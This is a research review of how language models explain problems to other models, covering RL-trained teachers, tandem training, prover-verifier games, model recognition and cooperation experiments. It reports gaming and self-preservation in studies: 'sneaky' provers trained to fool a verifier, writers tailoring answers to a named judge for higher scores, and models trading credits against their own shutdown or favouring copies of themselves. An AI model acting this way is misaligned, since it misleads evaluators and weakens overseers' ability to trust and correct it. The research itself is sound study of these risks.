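Every interval for the hints includes zero, so none of the four results is clear evidence of a benefit on its own. A benefit is still possible, and on AIME it could plausibly be 5 points. The longer notes helped in all four cases, and those from the other family's sender helped more. The comparison between senders is not quite fair, because GLM-5.3-Flash did some hidden reasoning before it wrote and the Qwen sender did not. Shen and colleagues chose the longer note because it did best on these problems, which tends to overstate its benefit. When they tested the Qwen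 sender's longer notes on AIME again, with a different answer format and twice as much room for the solver to reason, the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

These effects are small next to the gains of 20 points or more in some other experiments. The solver was already so strong on MATH500 that even a perfect note could add only 14 points, but AIME left 41 points to gain, so this can't be the whole explanation. The notes were also short compared with the solver's own AIME solutions, which averaged about 7,700 tokens. A hint could help only if it contained an idea that the solver would not have reached in all that working. The solvers in Choi and colleagues' experiment had far more to gain from the sender's text, because they never saw the original problem and had to answer without showing any steps. Those that read Aggarwal and colleagues' ordinary traces received a full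 solution with the answer at the end.

Results with a weaker solver support this explanation. On the easier problems of GSM8K, longer notes from two larger Qwen models raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy of 82.4% by 7.9 and 5.8 points, removing 45% and 33% of its errors. The senders often did some of the arithmetic despite their instructions, but excluding problems where the answer appeared in the note changed the gains by at most 0.4 points. On MATH500, the same solver gained only 3.2 and 1.5 points, although it had more errors to correct. A short note may not have been enough to fix its errors there.

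A note written to help the solver can still lower its score. When Qwen3.5-4B wrote the longer note for itself, its AIME score fell by 3.9 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.9). The writer and solver were the same model reading the same problem, so the solver probably had little to gain from the note, and nearly all of the fall would count as burden. On chemistry questions that called for a bare answer, notes from larger models did not help Qwen3-1.7B at all. When given a note, the solver more often added its own explanation and hit the 64-token limit.

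## Training a sender on its reader's success

Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score fell when it used notes it had written for itself. It couldn't learn from that result to write better notes because, like the other senders so far, it worked from a prompt with its weights fixed. In reinforcement learning, the sender writes several texts, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the sender's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. If the score depends on how well a reader does with the text, the sender can learn what helps without anyone having to define a good explanation.

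### Rewarding an explanation

One version comes from *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The sender receives both a problem and its full solution, and is trained to write the reasoning that connects them. Because the sender doesn't have to solve the problem, this avoids a common difficulty with hard problems, where a model that never finds the right answer never earns a reward to learn from.

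To score an explanation, Cetin and colleagues show it to a solver along with the problem and measure how strongly the solver would predict the correct solution. The solver writes nothing itself. The reward has two parts:

solution score = average log-probability of the solution's tokens, for a solver that has read the problem and the explanation

step penalty = average divergence between the sender's and the solver's predictions for each token of the explanation

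reward = solution score − 3 × step penalty

A token's log-probability is 0 when the solver assigns it a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. The sender therefore gets credit for an explanation that makes the solution more probable, even if the solver would still get the problem wrong.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 when both models make the same prediction. The sender sees the solution when it makes its predictions, while the solver sees only the problem and the explanation so far. Suppose there are two possible next words, and the sender gives one of them a probability of 90%. The divergence is 0.04 if the solver gives that word 80%, and 1.76 if the solver gives it 10%. The penalty is therefore small for a step the solver might have taken itself and large for one that makes sense only to someone who knows the answer.

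Both parts also include the worst token, with a weight of 0.01. Without this term, a sender could hide one impossible step in pages of easy text. The invented example below leaves out these small terms.

| Explanation | Solution score | Step penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies out the solution | −0.1 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Works towards it in small steps | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

If the sender is trained only on the solution score, it scores best by copying the solution, because a solver that has just read the solution can easily predict it. A sender that already knows the answer will quickly learn to do this. When Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty, their sender did learn to repeat the solution.

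The penalty does not stop the sender from giving the answer. A normal explanation still reaches the answer, and the sender loses reward only for getting there by steps the solver would not expect. The method therefore discourages unexplained answers but does not encourage the sender to leave any of the problem for the solver.

### How good were the explanations?

The sender and the solver that scored it were both 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. After training, the sender wrote explanations for about 17,000 maths and coding problems, and Cetin and colleagues trained new students on those explanations. This is distillation, so the scores below measure how well the students later solved problems on their own. Each score is an average over AIME 2024, 500 MATH problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

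| What the student trained on | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek R1's traces, 1,000 problems | 42.4% | 65.6% |
| The trained sender's explanations, 1,000 problems | 47.4% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek R1's traces, 17,000 problems | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| The trained sender's explanations, 17,000 problems | 49.5% | 73.2% |

The sender's explanations did better than DeepSeek R1's traces in every comparison, even though R1 is nearly a hundred times the sender's size and another model had tidied its traces. With 17,000 problems, the lead is small. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, it amounts to a single problem at both student sizes. The lead of 5 to 6 points with 1,000 problems is more convincing.

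Before the reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues briefly trained the sender on R1's traces so that it would learn the format. The sender's explanations were 39% longer on average than R1's tidied traces, so the students had more text to learn from.

Another comparison keeps the sender's size the same. Cetin and colleagues trained a second 7B model in the usual way, to solve problems, and used its traces to prepare a student for reinforcement learning. After that training, the student scored 38.6%, or 43.9% when GPT-4.1-mini cleaned up the traces first. A student prepared with the trained sender's explanations scored 50.5%. Being good at solving problems did not make the second model a good teacher. However, unlike the trained sender, it had to work without the solutions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

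The reward measures how a solver with fixed weights responds to one explanation, while the table shows how students perform after training on thousands. To check that the two measures are correlated, Cetin and colleagues took 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward and trained 16 students, one on each rank. The correlation between rank and student performance was above 0.89. Without the step penalty, the reward no longer tracked student performance at all. Students trained on the copied solutions averaged 34.1%, worse than with no further training.

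### Handing over in mid-sentence

A sender can also learn by solving problems with a weaker model. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) let the weaker model take over at random points, so the sender succeeds only if the weaker model can continue from what the sender has written. They define a solution as intelligible to the weaker model if these handovers do not cause the solution to fail.

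In one GSM8K problem, Julie spends $8 on green lettuce and $6 on red lettuce, both at $2 a pound, and the question is how many pounds she bought. A training episode would go like this:

1. Both models read the problem, each with its own prompt, and a coin toss decides which of them starts.
2. At each new word, another toss decides which model writes it. The sender might write "The total cost", the partner "is $14" and the sender "so she bought". Each model continues from the shared text, whoever wrote it.
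3. When the solution ends, a program compares the final number with the correct answer, 7.
4. If the number is right, training makes the sender more likely to write that solution. If it is wrong, the researchers discard the attempt.

The partner's weights never change, and the sender cannot predict when the partner will take over the writing. The chance that the sender writes all of any given ten words itself is about one in a thousand. After training, the sender solves the test problems alone.

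West and colleagues used two versions of Llama-2-7B. The sender had extra training on GSM8K and solved 39% of the test problems, while the partner was the general chat model and solved 24%. The extra training had also taught the sender to repeat every calculation inside double angle brackets, as GSM8K's own solutions do. The partner did not do this, so the brackets made it easy to see whether the sender adapted to its partner.

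Before tandem training, the brackets appeared in 99% of the sender's solutions. After 20 weight updates, they had disappeared and accuracy had fallen to 33%. Accuracy later settled at around 30%. When West and colleagues trained the sender the same way but without the partner, the brackets stayed in 99% of solutions and accuracy still fell, from 40% to 34%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the simple training method, which uses only successes and so favours easy problems. A refined version that also used failures and gave less weight to the partner's words kept accuracy at about 40%, and the brackets still disappeared.

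It is less clear why the brackets disappeared. In the main experiment, training made the sender more likely to write every word of a successful solution, including the half its partner had written, so the sender could have dropped the brackets just by imitating its partner. Even in the refined version, the partner's words had at least a fifth of their normal weight in training. The sender took on its partner's style, but this is weak evidence that the new solutions were easier for the partner to follow, especially since the brackets only repeated calculations already in the text.

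West and colleagues kept the sender's prompt in English and gave the partner prompts in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The sender switched to its partner's language within 80 updates for Bulgarian and within 50 for the other three. When the two models started in different languages, the sender first wrote in English for a while, even if neither model had been using it. Solutions that began in a mix of two languages often drifted into English and then succeeded more often, so training reinforced English until the partner's continued use of its own language outweighed this effect.

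### Tandem training on harder problems

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) removed the most obvious way for the sender to learn by imitation: they trained it only on words it wrote. The sender and its partner began as identical copies of Qwen3-4B, and only the sender learned, using about 40,000 competition maths problems. For comparison, they trained another copy alone in the ordinary way.

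They then had each trained model work on new problems with the partner, alternating paragraphs. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four sets of problems.

| Training | Alone | With the partner | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for drifting from the partner | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
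| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Tandem training barely lowered solo accuracy and made the pair about 2 points more accurate than ordinary training did. The gain was small but appeared on all four sets of problems. On the three sets that Jiao and colleagues tested for significance, it was 1.9 points (p = 0.01 in a one-sided test). When they chose the writer of each paragraph at random, with eight attempts per problem, the gain was 1.6 points.

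The penalty for drifting keeps the sender's predictions close to the weaker model's, much like the step penalty in Cetin and colleagues' reward. Used alone, the penalty for drifting made the sender easier to predict but worse at maths. In tandem training, the partner's continuations affect whether the attempt succeeds, so the sender also learns which departures from its partner's behaviour make success less likely.

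Ordinary training also led to more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while tandem training led to more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "This gives". The tandem-trained sender's text was 8.6% less surprising to the partner per token. Some of this difference could reflect shorter training, because the ordinary model's text was just as predictable when Jiao and colleagues stopped its training at the same step, though the model was then less accurate both alone and with the partner.

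Jiao and colleagues caution that a successful handover does not prove that the partner understood anything. The sender might repair its partner's mistakes, or each model might do its own share of the work.

### Convincing a weak checker

The idea of training a strong model to suit a weak reader predates both methods. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), the reader only had to judge whether a finished solution was right. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers to school maths problems, a model became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

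In each round of training, a small model, the verifier, first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The sender then wrote solutions that were meant to convince the verifier, and its role determined whether they had to be correct (helpful) or incorrect (sneaky). If a solution scored 0.8 above average, the sender gained 0.8 points when the answer suited its role and lost 0.8 when it didn't. It lost 1 point for any solution that scored below average. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round so that it would learn not to be fooled by the same tricks.

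The tricks became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five twice, getting 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the question.

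By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could before it began, and the sender was considerably more accurate. Its accuracy had improved only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The result mainly shows that clarity can be preserved, since the sender already had some training on human-written mathematics.

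The verifier also had to be weaker than the sender, but not too weak. Training worked when the verifier had itself been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the sender's compute. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the sender did not become harder to fool.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the sender into two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The rewriter loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. On school maths problems, the solving model scored 57.0%, the rewritten solutions 56.9%, and a single model trained the original way 22.3%.

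The split clearly preserved accuracy, but the 22.3% figure probably overstates the tax. The single model had to write its proof without working on the problem first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have held it back. They also did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The split is still attractive for a sender that must help a particular solver, because the explanation can change for each reader without any risk to the answer.

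### What each reward encourages

The readers in these experiments do different jobs, so a text that earns a high reward in one might earn little in another.

| Method | The reader's job in training | What raises the reward | Tempting shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding explanations | Predict a known solution | A likely solution, reached by steps the reader expects | Copy the solution |
| Tandem training | Write about half the words | A correct joint answer | Keep control of the text |
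| Prover-verifier game | Judge a finished solution | A correct solution that convinces | Exploit the reader's blind spots |

Each shortcut needed its own defence. Cetin and colleagues used the step penalty, and Kirchner and colleagues used the sneaky role. Tandem training relies on frequent handovers, because if control could change only at the end of a sentence, the sender could keep control by never finishing one. Jiao and colleagues added an extra coin toss after 32 tokens without a new word, because one model could otherwise write a whole step undisturbed in a long formula.

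Tandem training comes closest to help that leaves the solver something to do, since the partner must continue from unfinished work. In the other two methods, the reader normally gets a complete solution. But even in tandem training, the sender gains nothing by leaving the important steps to the partner, and it may write the answer itself on any of its turns. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) comes closer to a tutor's aims by rewarding the sender when a frozen student improves on closely related problems, so giving away the answer to the current problem should bring little reward.

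### Would another reader benefit?

A sender that trains with one reader may learn to explain clearly, or it may learn to suit that reader's peculiarities. The language experiments show an extreme case of the second outcome, where a sender switches to Bulgarian because its partner writes in Bulgarian. Most other readers are then worse served. Model families usually differ much less than languages do, but the same process could lead a sender to skip a step that only its training partner can fill in.

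A direct test would train a sender with a reader from one model family and then measure how much it helps a reader from another. None of the main experiments did this. The explanations from Cetin and colleagues' sender helped a student more than four times the size of the one used for the reward, but both students were Qwen2.5 models. The sender also wrote useful explanations for a type of arithmetic puzzle it had not trained on, which shows transfer to a new task but not to a new reader. West and colleagues paired Llama-2 models only with each other, and their program required both models to divide text into the same tokens. In Jiao and colleagues' experiment, the sender's only partner was the model from which its own training started. Kim and Lee trained a Llama-2 rewriter with a verifier from a different family, Qwen2, but did not try the rewriter with a second verifier.

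The largest change of reader was in Kirchner and colleagues' study, which trained the sender with a small verifier and then tested its solutions on people. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. They also found the sneaky ones harder to catch, although the researchers warn that this result came from a flawed pilot study. If a solution that is clearer to a small GPT-4 model is also clearer to a person, it will probably be clearer to a Llama or Qwen model too. However, checking a solution is easier than continuing one, so this does not settle whether a trained sender would help a solver from another model family.

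*Sherpa* (2026) measured the loss between readers more directly, though with simulated types of student instead of model families. It describes a Ministral-3-8B sender that trained with four types and then taught those four and three new ones. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 59.4% for the familiar types and from 39.8% to 49.2% for the new ones. The share of the improvement that carried over was

(49.2 − 39.8) / (59.4 − 39.5) = 9.4 / 19.9 ≈ 47%

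About half of what the sender had learned was therefore useful to students in general, and the rest helped only the types it had trained with. In a separate test of six fixed teaching strategies, students from three model families responded to the same strategies but improved by very different amounts, with Gemma improving least. If this holds more widely, changing the student's model family should have a larger effect on how much a trained sender helps than on which approach it should take.

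Results with senders that were never trained for a reader support the same conclusion. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 senders by how much their partial traces helped Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and then by how much they helped Llama-3.2-1B. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, and rankings based on OLMo-3-7B, from a third model family, agreed with them almost as well. In Aggarwal and colleagues' study, the senders that helped most varied much more from solver to solver, but the study had only four senders, and all their traces ended with the answer.

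These rankings compare senders with very different habits, such as a model that writes 700 tokens and one that writes 5,700. A trained sender's advantage may come from much smaller differences, which may not help every reader. Both tandem studies propose replacing the single partner with a pool of varied ones. A sender would then gain little from habits that suit only one partner, and holding one model family out of the pool would show how well the sender explains things to a reader it didn't train with.

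## What models know about a named partner and what they do with it

A sender that trains with a solver can learn the solver's habits from thousands of scored attempts. A sender given only the solver's name has to rely on whatever its training data contained about that model, which may be nothing. To use the name, the sender has to know what the solver can and can't do. Most tests of what models know about each other instead measure whether they can recognise a model from its writing, which a model could do without knowing the other model's abilities.

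### Recognising a model from its writing

In the same paper as the maths experiment, Choi and colleagues asked models to identify which model family had written each of a set of responses. They could choose GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama or Mistral, or say they couldn't tell. The responses came from six datasets covering maths, programming, news summaries, general conversation, elections and moral judgments, with 100 items from each.

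The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the GPT family,

precision = GPT responses labelled "GPT" / all responses labelled "GPT"

recall = GPT responses labelled "GPT" / all GPT responses

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An identifier that labels everything "GPT" has perfect recall but poor precision. Two of the nine models that wrote the responses were GPT models. If all nine wrote equally many, the precision of this identifier is 2/9 and its F1 is

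2 × 2/9 × 1 / (2/9 + 1) ≈ 0.36

The first two rows of the table show the F1 scores of two GPT and two Claude models, averaged by family.

| Identifier | GPT | Claude | DeepSeek | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude models | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Always answers "GPT" | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choi and colleagues concluded that models reliably identify members of their own family. For the GPT models, though, the scores look much more like the result of a tendency to answer "GPT". GPT was the first option on the list, but shuffling the options barely changed the scores, so the models seem to have favoured the name rather than its position. The Claude models did somewhat better, with F1 scores above 0.4 for both GPT and Claude, compared with about 0.31 for each from guessing randomly between the two.

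Identifiers chose the right family 33.8% of the time for models released before the identifier's training cutoff, and 14.9% of the time for models released after it. Guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. Choi and colleagues attributed the difference to familiarity, because an identifier may have been trained on text by the older models. However, GPT-4o-mini and the two Llama models had training cutoffs before any of the nine models came out, so their results count only toward the 14.9%. If these identifiers were also worse at the task, their weaker ability explains part of the gap.

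Exact versions were much harder to identify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to name four models from their code and was right between 0% and 26% of the time. All four models came out before its training data ended. It never correctly named Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, although it reportedly put it in the right size range 75% of the time. The 75% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's size.

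*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava et al., 2025) found even less sign of recognition. Ten models tried to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten, and they were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though these models had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time. In their reasoning, models often treated GPT and Claude as the leading families and associated them with good writing.

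The newest models are far better at this. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then tried to name the author of each text without a list of candidates.

| Identifier | Right developer: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right developer: texts from eight others | Exact model, all texts |
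|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Some models still have the old habit of naming a famous developer. The three best identifiers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. But these two may actually write like Claude. Anthropic has accused both developers of training on Claude's output, and the identifiers found the same dry wit in the two models' texts as in Claude's.

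A model can recognise another model's developer without having read that model's writing. Opus 5.5 recognised the developers of two models that came out after it, presumably because a developer's style carries over from one version to the next. Models take longer to become recognisable by name. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models from before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026. Its training data runs to June 2026, so it could have read about some of these newer models, but the data probably contained too little of their writing for it to learn what distinguished each one.

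A model's answers can contain enough clues to identify exactly which model wrote them. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a program that works out which of 94 models gave a set of 40 one-word answers to requests such as "Name a fruit", and is right 92.5% of the time. It compares the answers with a stored sample from each model and looks for repeated oddities, such as answering "petrichor" where most models answer "lavender". A language model reading a single text has no stored samples to compare it with.

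### What a name reveals

Bai and colleagues also asked models what various model names referred to. Most matched the names of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models to the right family, but few recognised GLM. A model can even fail to recognise that a name is its own. GPT-5, while trying to identify the author of a text, dismissed one option on the grounds that GPT-5 "isn't released yet".

A model can know another model's family without knowing its strengths. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a model delegate parts of a task to any of ten others. They first used a separate set of tasks to rank the models on seven skills, such as calculation and finding information. They then counted how often the model delegated to the one ranked highest on the skill it needed.

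| What the model knew about the others | Chose the best-suited model |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Names, plus a profile of test results it could look up | 29.5% |
| The same profile, also placed in its instructions | 20.8% |
| A profile based on developers' claims and public rankings, also placed in its instructions | 7.5% |

Choosing at random would be right about 10% of the time, so the names helped very little. The profile based on public information did worse than names alone. Public information is what a sender most likely read about a solver during training, so the sender's general impression of the solver may be a poor guide to particular tasks.

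These percentages probably make the choices look worse than they were. Some rankings were based on very few tasks (11 for one skill for Claude Opus 4.7), so the top-ranked model was not always the best. Choosing the second-best model may also have done little harm, since better choices did not measurably improve the final results. The models chose others from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem in a system where a language model picks other models for a task. When the descriptions of those models lacked popularity figures, the language model relied on its own assumptions about them and often chose poorly.

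A more direct test for explanations would give a sender the solver's name and a set of problems, and have it predict which ones the solver would get wrong. Researchers could compare these predictions with ones based on a few of the solver's past answers, the evidence that Saha and colleagues gave their senders.

### Writing for a known judge

A model that knows its reader can also write to please it. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, either to compare models or to provide feedback for training. Choi and colleagues tested whether knowing the judge's name gives the writer an advantage. They took 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and had each model answer every question twice. One prompt told it that a named model would evaluate the answer, and the other called the judge "Anonymous". The judge then compared the two answers. The score was

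win-lose ratio = times the judge preferred the answer written for it by name / (100 − that number)

If the judge prefers 60 of the 100 answers written by a model that knew its name, the ratio is 60/40 = 1.5. Most of the ratios were above 1, so knowing the judge's name usually helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote more detailed answers when they knew the judge was o4-mini, and o4-mini preferred them.

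The main exception was DeepSeek, which had a ratio of 0.63 when it wrote for itself, or about 39 wins in 100. Choi and colleagues described this as a fall in performance, but it may come partly or entirely from ties, which the formula counts against the answer written for a named judge. If each version wins 40 of 100 comparisons and the other 20 are ties, the ratio is 40/60 = 0.67, although the name made no difference. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers define the ratio as one version's wins divided by the other's, which would leave ties out, so it is unclear which ratio they calculated. If they did count ties against the answer written for a named judge, the ratios above 1 would be more impressive.

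The results do not establish that writers knew what a particular judge liked. Many judges favour detail, and a writer that knows a language model will read its answer may just add more detail. Swapping the answers between judges would help to show whether writers tailored them to a particular judge, and swapping explanations between named solvers would help in the same way.

Either result can be a problem for an evaluator. In the maths experiment, the solver's answer could be marked right or wrong whatever the solver thought of the explanation, but a judge's preference has no such check, so a writer can raise its score by appealing to the judge's tastes without giving the user a better answer. Repeated rewards in training could strengthen this behaviour. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend hiding model names during evaluation. Hiding the judge's name works well because the writer never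 sees any of the judge's text. Hiding the writer's identity from the judge is much harder now that the best models can recognise the developer of almost any text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

### What a model will give up for its partner

The sender in the maths experiment had nothing to lose by helping. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) gave models choices where helping meant giving something up. They wanted to know whether models help because they care about the partner's outcome or because they expect to benefit themselves. They asked each model to imagine that it lived on a platform where it earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits per round to keep running. If its balance fell below zero, the platform would shut it down permanently.

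There were four types of choice:

- **Credits:** The partner gets 40 credits, or the model gets some other number. The number at which the model is equally likely to choose either option shows how much it values the partner's credits.
- **Its own survival:** The model has 9 credits and the partner has 20. The model can take 1 credit, which leaves it with exactly enough to pay for the round, or give the partner 10,000 credits and be shut down.
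- **The partner's survival:** The balances are reversed. The model can take 100 credits and let the partner shut down, or give the partner the 1 credit it needs.
- **Tasks:** Both earn the same, but the model can accept less of the work it prefers so that the partner gets more of the work that the model itself prefers. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, preferred labelling data to tutoring.

Perrault and Wilder described the partner in seven ways. Four called it the model's own continuation, a fork of the model, another instance of the same model with a different history, or a different model. The other three also called it a different model, but added that it had similar goals, had similar capabilities, or spent spare resources on video games. They gave the model no name except its own, so they tested only the effect of the described relationship.

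In the basic version, the partner would not learn what the model had chosen. In the second, future partners could see all the choices, which gave the model a reason to build a good reputation. The third told the model that it was in a simulation used for training, which would run many times, and that its score would be its average number of credits. This version did not involve meeting the same partner again.

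| Version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices hidden from the partner | Values credits equally for itself and its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals, and values other partners' credits less | Broadly similar, with some protection against shutdown for every partner | Very generous to nearly every partner, less so to the one that plays video games |
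| Choices public | More generous with credits and tasks, but not with survival | More generous to partners less like itself | Little change |
| Many runs, scored on average credits | Much less generous | Less generous | Favours credits for its own copies over credits for others |

GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork". Apart from the label, the prompts described both in the same way, as an instance with the same weights and context as the model itself. Perrault and Wilder saw this as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol cares about a partner's outcome when the partner seems close enough to itself. The phrase "your own continuation" may instead have implied that the model would survive in some form, which would make the choice more self-interested.

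When choices became public, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous, which suggests that they helped partly for their reputation. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, so reputation seems to explain little of its generosity. Its figure for sacrificing itself for its continuation is very uncertain in the public version, because it refused to answer 43 of the 48 questions.

In the third version, models had a good reason to help their own copies. Suppose the same model fills both roles across runs. The two instances earn an average of 5,000 credits in that round if it always gives up its place so that its partner gets 10,000, but only 0.5 if it always takes the 1 credit. Fable 5.1 moved towards the cooperative strategy by valuing its copies' credits more highly than other partners' and by becoming more willing to let a copy shut down for a larger payment. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly took the immediate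 credits for themselves. They may have overlooked the advantage of cooperating with copies, or taken the mention of a score as an instruction to earn as much as possible.

Perrault and Wilder caution that small changes in wording can greatly change the behaviour of current models, so the results may not hold in other situations. The models may also have been acting as they thought they were supposed to in the test. In the basic version, GLM 5.3 mentioned in 19% of its responses that the situation might be artificial, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers saw GLM's full reasoning but only summaries of Fable's.

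### Being told that a partner is similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave models a similarity score instead of a description. The models played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A player who expects to defect considers switching to cooperation. If a similar partner makes the same switch with probability b, and otherwise defects, then

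expected payoff from switching = 2b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b

This is better than 1 if b is above ½. The argument is controversial because switching only gives the player evidence of what a similar partner is likely to do, and does not cause the partner to switch.

Without a similarity score, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. Six of those eight always defected when the score was 0% but always cooperated by the time it reached 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of runs when the score was 80%, then fell to zero at 100%. The researchers ran each case only ten times, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

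The models did not examine the scores very carefully. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more when the score was higher, even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. When models judged similarity themselves from another model's answers and reasoning, they gave scores of at least 62%, even on difficult exam questions that the two had answered very differently. A sender that overestimates its similarity to the solver might leave out steps it would not need itself.

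Telling a model that it is playing against itself has a smaller and less consistent effect. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models contributed to a common fund over several rounds, and telling them this changed their contributions by at most 4 points. It led most models to contribute less if they had been instructed to favour the common good and more if they had been instructed to be selfish.

### Cooperation with an unnamed player

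Models also differ greatly when they know nothing about their partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts called the partner only "another player". In the cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5%. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or reasoning ability did.

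Part of this gap comes from the opponents. GPT-5 Nano played against 15 other language models, itself and some fixed strategies, while Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after it had defected. If opponents cooperate in a share q of the rounds, its cooperation rate should be roughly

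0.928q + 0.045(1 − q)

This gives 71% when q is 0.75 and 31% when q is 0.3, so a less friendly set of opponents could have cut its score by more than half. GPT-5 Nano's score would hardly change, because it almost always defected regardless of what its opponent did.

Cooperation also changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, which all faced the same kinds of opponents, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A model's knowledge of an earlier version of its partner may therefore be a poor guide to the current one.

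Models with similar overall cooperation rates can also behave differently. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices in round nine and never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but it may also not have considered that the game was ending.

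### Willingness to help and skill in explaining

These games measure what a model will do for a partner when their interests conflict. A sender and a solver share a goal, so GPT-5 Nano's habit of defecting does not mean that it would explain a maths problem badly. Fable 5.1's generosity with credits also does not mean that it can find the step a weak solver is missing. In Affonso's coordination games, where players mostly benefit from matching their choices, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, with no clear pattern by developer. Coordination games are closer to the sender's situation, but the models still choose an option rather than write an explanation.

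Senders in the maths experiment may still have been more willing to make an effort for themselves or another model in their family, which would fit the larger identity effect within a family. GPT-5.6 Sol's treatment of its "continuation" makes this conceivable, but it valued another instance of itself with a different history less, and a different model from the same developer is even more distant. Comparing how much senders wrote and reasoned for each solver would be a useful first check.

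*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, across four games, models cooperate better when their internal processing is similar. In one game, players put money into a shared fund, so their willingness to help matters. In another, they guess each other's secret words, which depends more on understanding the partner. Similar models may be more willing to help each other, better at understanding each other, or both.

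An experiment could charge the sender for each explanation to distinguish unwillingness to help from unsuccessful help. If the sender declines to pay when it knows the solver needs help, it is unwilling. If it pays and the solver still fails, either the explanation was not good enough for that solver or the problem was too hard for the solver.

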